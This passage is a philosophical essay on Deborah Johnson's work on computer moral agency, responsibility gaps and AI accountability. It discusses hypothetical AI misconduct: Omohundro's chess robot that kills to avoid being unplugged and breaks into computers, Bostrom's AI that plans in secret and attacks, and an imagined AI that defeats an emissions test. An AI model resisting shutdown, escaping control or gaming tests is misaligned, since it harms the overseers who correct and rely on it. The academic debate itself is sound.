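Johnson concludes that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. For existing computers, this follows from the traditional account, provided they have no intendings of their own, but the claim is much harder to support for all future ones. She answers the point about neural networks by saying that we cannot know whether their non-determinism is, or will be, like human freedom. That is a good reason to withhold judgment about future machines, but it cannot show that none will ever qualify.

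She also argues that computers can never be moral agents because they will always be the direct or indirect products of human decisions. They probably will be, but it is not obvious why something people made could not be an agent. Parents and teachers shape a child's abilities, and the child still grows up to be responsible for what he or she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that engineering and programming undermine a robot's autonomy and so disqualify it as a moral agent. They would still have to explain why an engineer's influence undermines autonomy when genes and upbringing do not.

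The triad of designer, artifact and user does not rule out computers as moral agents either. John also needed a gun that somebody else had designed, and Johnson still regards him as a moral agent. Depending on others therefore cannot by itself disqualify a computer, so her case rests on freedom.

Johnson's appeal to freedom has force against opponents who accept the traditional account of moral agency and think computers satisfy it, but it begs the question against Floridi and Sanders, who reject that account. She says she is using the traditional idea, not defending it, and traces it to Descartes's doctrine that animals and machines behave from necessity. Starting from a contrast between free people and determined machines assumes most of her conclusion. She conceded that talk of "internal" and "outward" states might similarly beg the question against non-human agents.

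People who agree that moral agents must be free still disagree about what freedom is. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think people can act freely even if everything they do has a prior cause, as long as they act for their own reasons. A compatibilist would not rule out a computer as a moral agent just because its program determines what it does, but would ask whether it has reasons of its own.

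Powers thinks that some computers could have intendings to act. His 2013 paper builds on his work with Johnson, but he says it "departs significantly" from that work. He keeps most of the traditional account, including the requirement of an intending to act. But he takes intending to be something like planning, while Johnson takes it to be an exercise of non-deterministic freedom. On his view, John and Jack would differ because John had settled on a plan, which requires nothing mysterious.

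Powers also distinguishes external from internal intentionality. A shovel has the external kind, because its designer shaped the handle for a human hand. He and Johnson had agreed that all artifacts have external intentionality. Powers now adds that a computer could also have internal states that are about the world and serve as its own reasons for acting. If a computer represented Jones as standing at certain coordinates and as someone to be killed, and killed him because of those representations, Powers thinks we would be tempted to call it a moral agent, though not if an electrical surge had caused the killing. He assumes that human beings are entirely material, with no "undesignable soul" that a computer would necessarily lack.

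One could object that the computer's representations mean something only to its programmers. Powers replies that he can think of no evidence that would show this, and that we cannot directly inspect other people's reasons either. Like Johnson, he is arguing from ignorance, but he has to show only that a computer moral agent is possible in principle, while she has to show that it is impossible. He has the better case on that question, although he does not show that any existing computer has reasons of its own.

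Other philosophers have reached conclusions like Johnson's without her view of freedom. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms may behave as moral agents would but are not moral agents, because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel. This argument avoids the puzzle about determinism, though Powers would disagree with it, since he does not think a moral agent has to be conscious. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". Unlike Johnson's claim, which she meant to hold permanently, theirs is about the AI of early 2025, and later systems could make it out of date.

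Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, propose giving up the theoretical dispute over the conditions for moral agency because practical needs are becoming more pressing. Johnson had a practical motive too. At the end of the 2006 paper, she warns that if people regard computers as independent agents, they will more easily believe that technology develops by its own logic and be less inclined to intervene. This is a good reason to keep paying attention to designers, whatever future machines turn out to be like, but it is not evidence about whether those machines will have reasons of their own. Joanna Bryson's position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, avoids this problem because she accepts that people may well be able to build machines with the capacities of moral agents, but argues that they have no good reason to do it.

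## What has she argued about AI and responsibility since then?

In 2011 Johnson started a project on artificial agents with a grant from the National Science Foundation. She used the term for machines and programs that carry out tasks for people without their direct control, such as search engines, drones and driverless cars. In her 2006 paper she had denied that computers could be moral agents. This left a problem that other philosophers had already raised, which is that perhaps nobody is responsible when a machine does harm that nobody expected.

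### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He thinks it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. A learning machine can change the rules it acts on while it is running, so its makers gradually lose control of it. In one of his examples, AIBO, a robot dog, might learn that galloping makes its battery last longer and then gallop into a small child. Matthias thinks nobody can justly be blamed for the collision because nobody could have foreseen it.

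In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He considers whether to blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself for what such a weapon does, and rejects all three. He concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replied to both of them. She thinks they describe technology as if each invention led automatically to the next, until people end up with machines they cannot control. On the STS view she had adopted, funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public all influence what engineers build. A machine that nobody can understand or control will therefore come into use only if many people decide to develop, release and accept it. She cites a 2012 report for the US Defense Department, which suggested that military research would concentrate less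 on robot autonomy and more on helping humans make decisions.

Even if people did accept such a machine, deciding that nobody should answer for it would be a separate step. The law already holds people responsible for some things they cannot control. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer that was not at fault may still have to pay for the harm its product does.

Johnson thinks the responsibility at issue is accountability, as in her work with Mulvey. She now uses a fuller definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which people answer to a forum, such as a court or the public, that can question them, pass judgment and impose consequences. After an accident, the forum can ask the designer whether the design was adequate, the manufacturer whether the parts met the specifications, and the users whether they followed the instructions. The forum can still ask these questions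 when the machine is complicated, though they are harder to answer.

Johnson admits that a responsibility gap is possible if the people who want one win the argument. Her article for Reason magazine has a less cautious title, "Don't Fear the Robots! Human Responsibility Will Keep Them in Check." In it, she expects lawyers, insurers and the media to make developers fear liability.

Johnson seems right that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, but Sparrow could agree. He wrote that growing military use of AI "seems inevitable", but there would be little point in his calling a weapon unethical unless people could decide not to use it.

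Her reply to Matthias is weaker, because his objection is about fairness. A society could make sure that somebody always pays compensation, but paying does not make a person blameworthy, and after a massacre people would want more than compensation. Johnson gave a better answer in 2020, after a lecture that The Chautauquan Daily reported on. She said the responsible people are those who design and test AI systems and then release them "knowing that they don't really understand how they work". Designers control whether they release a system, so it can be fair to blame them for taking that risk, even if they could not have predicted the particular harm.

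In 2014, she used the driverless car as an example, writing that nobody could know whether people would ever use such cars because developers still had to convince regulators and the public that they were safe enough. Google's test cars still had people in them at the time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. That settles whether people would use driverless cars, but regulators still influence where and how the cars drive.

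### Who decides what "autonomy" means?

Merel Noorman, a researcher in the Netherlands, worked with Johnson on the project. In *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014), Noorman and Johnson argue that people use "autonomy" as a metaphor and then treat it as a black box, without asking what a particular robot does by itself. They examine how the people involved understand autonomy and put it into practice.

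In a set of recommendations from the same project, Johnson and Noorman (2014) list several things computer scientists mean by "autonomy." Some mean a high level of automation, others the ability to navigate using an internal model of the surroundings, and others only that a machine responds to what its sensors detect. None of these is the free will that philosophers usually have in mind. A drone may count as autonomous because it can take off from and land on an aircraft carrier, which is very different from choosing whom to kill. An operator may still have to watch it and take over in unusual conditions. Officials who hear only that the drone is autonomous may forget to give the operator the information and training to do so.

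Noorman developed the point about responsibility in her own paper, *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013). She argues that the people involved negotiate who is responsible for a robot, as well as what it should do. The joint *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), available online from Technology and Society, advises people to settle this early, while they can still change the design. For example, a vehicle's designers can build in a recorder so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

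Johnson and Noorman also recommend treating an artificial agent as a sociotechnical system. They describe a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver care from remote doctors. Its engineers have to test it properly, the hospital has to train its staff, and whoever buys the robot has to check that it will not disrupt other hospital procedures. Someone who considers only the robot and its operator will miss these duties.

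All four recommendations rest on the principle that humans are responsible for artificial agents. This is in slight tension with the 2014 paper, in which Johnson says that people in the future could choose almost any arrangement, and might even expect robots to explain themselves. The principle is best read as advice about which arrangement to choose. She defends it mainly on the practical ground that human responsibility keeps pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

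### The people behind "autonomous" AI

Johnson wrote most of her later work on AI with Mario Verdicchio, an Italian computer scientist. By then, public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were warning that AI could escape human control. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Johnson and Verdicchio blame much of this fear on careless language, including that of AI researchers. They call the main fault "sociotechnical blindness", which means overlooking the people who design, pay for, launch and maintain AI systems.

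They also give their own definition of machine autonomy, which involves nothing like human freedom. Suppose a program buys shares in the best company on the market, and two companies tie for first. One version of the program prompts its user to choose. Another picks the company whose name comes first in the alphabet, or uses a random number. The second version is more autonomous because it selects its action while running, based on conditions in its environment and without human help.

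An autonomous program may still surprise people, because they do not know what input it will receive. But Johnson and Verdicchio say its programming and hardware limit the surprises. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may not know which room it is in but can be sure it is not climbing the walls. Microsoft's Twitter bot learned racial slurs from users but did not learn to use internet banking.

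They use this argument against Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who imagined a chess-playing robot that kills the person trying to unplug it, because it cannot win games when switched off. The robot might also break into computers to get money for chess books. Johnson and Verdicchio object that "self-protection" is only a metaphor when applied to a robot, and that a chess robot could kill someone only if people had given it the necessary sensors, moving parts and software. In *AI Anxiety*, also from 2017, they ask "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?"

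This does not really answer Omohundro. He argues that a machine that plans well enough will work out that staying switched on helps it achieve almost any goal, even if nobody programs it to protect itself. It could act on that conclusion without anything like a human fear of death.

The point about hardware was also stronger in 2017 than it is now. Designers then usually gave a program a fairly short list of possible actions. AI agents can now write and run their own code and operate websites and other people's software, so one that can post on social media may well be able to use internet banking too. Johnson and Verdicchio thought machines like Omohundro's were impossible with the computing of 2017 and "for the foreseeable future". That now looks wrong, at least about breaking into computers, which AI agents can now do. Their question about the knife is still a good one, but it now applies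 to passwords and network access as well.

*AI Anxiety* also replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that improves itself, plans in secret and then attacks humanity. Johnson and Verdicchio compare this to a stock exchange where programs keep trading when there are no longer any people who want money or companies behind the shares. They say Bostrom skips to the end of a long process and leaves out the human decisions that would lead there.

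Bostrom could agree that people would make those decisions and still worry about what happens afterwards. Knowing whose fault it was does not help people much if they have built a machine they cannot stop. Johnson and Verdicchio partly accept this. They write that "inadequately bounded AI" can get out of control, that this is already a real possibility for some systems, and that switching a system off will be more disruptive as people come to depend on it. They disagree with the alarmists more about where to look for danger than about whether it exists. They advise readers to "follow the humans", including those who might profit from an AI that harms others.

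### The Volkswagen case

In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) use the Volkswagen emissions case to work out what part software can play in wrongdoing. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company's diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls on during the test and off on the road, where emissions rose to up to 40 times the legal limit.

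Johnson and Mario Verdicchio begin with two familiar kinds of agency. An alarm clock that wakes someone has causal agency, because it makes something happen. A person who wakes someone on purpose also has intentional agency, and only intentional agency can make an agent responsible. The Volkswagen software had causal agency, since the fraud could not have happened without it, but it had no intentional agency and so could not be responsible.

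Johnson and Verdicchio then add "triadic agency", in which a user, a designer and an artifact together produce a result. By the user they mean whoever commissions the artifact, so here the user is Volkswagen's top management, not the drivers. Management wanted a car that performed well and passed the test. The engineers, as the designers, wrote the software that made the car appear to do both. Management later said the engineers had acted alone. But Johnson and Verdicchio point out that management had set both goals, and that it may have created a culture in which engineers were afraid to admit they could not meet them.

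The triad resembles the one in her 2006 paper, except that she and Verdicchio now say artifacts have intentionality only metaphorically. The change may be mostly in the wording, but the newer wording makes it harder to mistakenly hold a program responsible.

Johnson and Verdicchio also imagine a future Volkswagen that replaces its engineers with an AI. Management tells the AI to make the car pass the test without making it more expensive, and the AI comes up with the same trick. They think that holding the AI responsible "would make no sense and do no good". AI now writes software on request, so this case is much less futuristic than it was in 2018. It is also harder than the original, because the engineers knew they were cheating and here it is possible that no human did. Management could still be to blame for negligence, though not fraud, for not checking how the AI had met its goal.

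### Robots, animals and empathy

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) argue that comparing robots to animals is misleading. Some writers suggest treating robots as people treat animals, which also act unpredictably and inspire affection. John Danaher, who writes the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, disagrees with much of Johnson and Verdicchio's argument in *Are robots like animals?* (2019).

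They argue mainly that animals can suffer and robots cannot, so the reason people have duties to animals does not apply to robots. They extend this to future robots, which might have states that people call suffering but would suffer only metaphorically. Danaher finds little argument for this beyond a strong intuition. He thinks that people have to judge by behaviour, because nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, and that a robot that consistently behaved like a sentient animal would deserve the same treatment.

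Danaher is right that they have not shown that no robot could ever suffer. His test has a problem too, because a company can build a robot to whimper when someone kicks it. If the designers wanted to imitate pain, that explains the whimper whether or not the robot feels anything, while a dog's whimper has no such explanation.

The second comparison is about liability. If a horse gets loose and wrecks a market, its owner may have to pay, and some writers would apply the same rule to the owner of a robot. Johnson and Verdicchio also want people to be liable for robots, but because robots are manufactured products. They say that humans have complete knowledge of a robot's circuitry and that human coders wrote its software. Danaher doubts that anyone knows this much, and adds that some software is opaque. His objection is stronger now, because the behaviour of many AI systems comes mainly from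 training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote line by line.

The third is about cruelty. Kate Darling, who studies robots at MIT, has argued that people who are cruel to robots may become crueller to each other. Johnson and Verdicchio doubt that there is strong evidence of such an effect with animals, since farmers and slaughterhouse workers do not generally turn violent towards people. If cruelty to robots did have this effect, one remedy would be to stop making robots that look human or appear to suffer, which is not possible with animals. Danaher agrees that the comparison with animals adds little here.

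Johnson does worry about a different effect on human relationships. At a conference in Norway, which the University of Bergen reported in *AI – Changing News and Emotions?*, she said that people might start to imitate robots' displays of feeling. They might come to think empathy is only a matter of making the right facial movements, and expect no more from each other. She also feared that news organisations would use software that reads emotions to tailor stories until readers responded as the organisations wanted.

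### Deepfakes in elections

Johnson's work with Nicholas Diakopoulos, a specialist in computational journalism, is about people who use AI to deceive. Deepfakes are AI-generated recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did. In *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?*, Diakopoulos and Johnson (2019) described seven ways deepfakes might cause trouble, including faked scandalous audio, voter intimidation and invented corruption among journalists. Writing scenarios in advance follows her earlier advice to consider the ethics of a technology before it is widely used.

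In her 2020 lecture, she argued that deepfakes harm viewers, because the makers manipulate them and so use them as means to an end. Deepfakes also harm the reputations of the people they show. She said they harm institutions too, because voters who distrust an election will distrust its result, which hurts the winners as well as the losers. Before the lecture, she told The Chautauquan Daily that she was most worried about a fake appearing late in a campaign, with too little time left to expose it.

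She proposed teaching people to spot fakes, helping candidates monitor what circulates about them, developing detection software, and having platforms label or remove deceptive videos. Each remedy has limits. She compared detection to an arms race and said that American courts are reluctant to police political speech even when they know it is harmful. She did not want to ban deepfakes altogether, because people can also use them openly for parody, museum exhibits or translated speeches.

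One of her examples was a fake video of Barack Obama, made by fitting his face to a performance by the actor Jordan Peele. AI can now produce a convincing video from a written description, without a performer, so looking for visible flaws has become a less reliable defence. Her account of the harms applies just as well to these newer fakes.

### Accountability as a social practice

After the lecture, Johnson said she had started working on accountability in AI, and that for a long time she had thought "we're being set up to accept that nobody is responsible". This work led to an article, "Algorithmic Accountability in the Making" (2021), in which she treats accountability as a social practice. A bank that uses an algorithm to refuse someone a loan could publish the code, or have the software print a list of reasons, and still not be accountable. Under the definition she adopted in 2014, somebody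 at the bank would have to justify its use of the algorithm to people who could question the answer and impose consequences.

In *Ethical AI Is Not about AI* (2023), a short piece for the ACM's magazine, Johnson and Verdicchio also question whether adding ethics to AI produces ethical AI. They argue that the two would have to be the same sort of thing to be added together, and they doubt that ethics is computational. They suggest that social conventions and practices might connect the two.

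Some computer scientists would disagree. Ronald Arkin, whose work Johnson discussed in 2014, designs software to make military robots follow ethical rules. He argues that robots could sometimes behave better than soldiers because they have no drive to preserve themselves and no emotions to cloud their judgment. He could be right even if ethics as a whole is not computational, since a programmed rule may still prevent some killings. But somebody would still have to choose the rule and answer for its failures, and Johnson cares most about that part of ethics.

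### The 2025 volume and the debate over AI agents

*Computer Ethics Across Disciplines: Deborah G. Johnson and Algorithmic Accountability* followed her 2021 award. Its contributors include philosophers, computer scientists, cognitive scientists and STS scholars. Two of them, Jeroen van den Hoven and her former co-author Keith Miller, helped to establish computer ethics, and others belong to later generations. Noorman and Verdicchio (2025) present algorithmic accountability as the book's main theme, alongside moral agency, transparency, gender and technology, and the teaching of ethics.

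In their introduction, Noorman and Verdicchio call humans the only full-fledged moral agents "for now". Johnson wrote in 2006 that computers could never be moral agents, so her collaborators have left open a possibility she ruled out. This does not weaken their case for human accountability, which depends only on what today's machines are like.

Others have recently come to conclusions close to hers. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) use sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency emerges from social interactions, is not a property of an individual machine or person, and cannot be separated from accountability. They add that companies may have an incentive to call their models "agentic", because the word can shift blame from the company to the model. Sanguinetti (2026), in *We're talking about AI all wrong*, similarly objects to stories that portray AI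 as an autonomous, alien force. But Timaite and Castelle also say that whether something counts as an agent can vary with the observer and the legal setting, which is hard to reconcile with Johnson's "never".

In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) divides the responsibility gap into parts and thinks there is a gap in accountability but not in culpability, meaning blame. Johnson could accept much of this, because she had argued only that technology does not make a gap inevitable. The title of her 2021 article also implies that people have not finished building accountability for algorithms.

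Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, depart further from her view. They propose that courts treat some AI-generated conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without regarding the AI as a person or as conscious. They apply the idea to recent lawsuits, including wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider, and say it preserves human responsibility. It might help in the imaginary Volkswagen case, where fraud requires intent and perhaps no human had it. Johnson says intentions in artifacts are only metaphorical, but a court could use the metaphor to make the company pay. The risk, on her view, is that people would start to take the metaphor literally and stop asking what the managers did.
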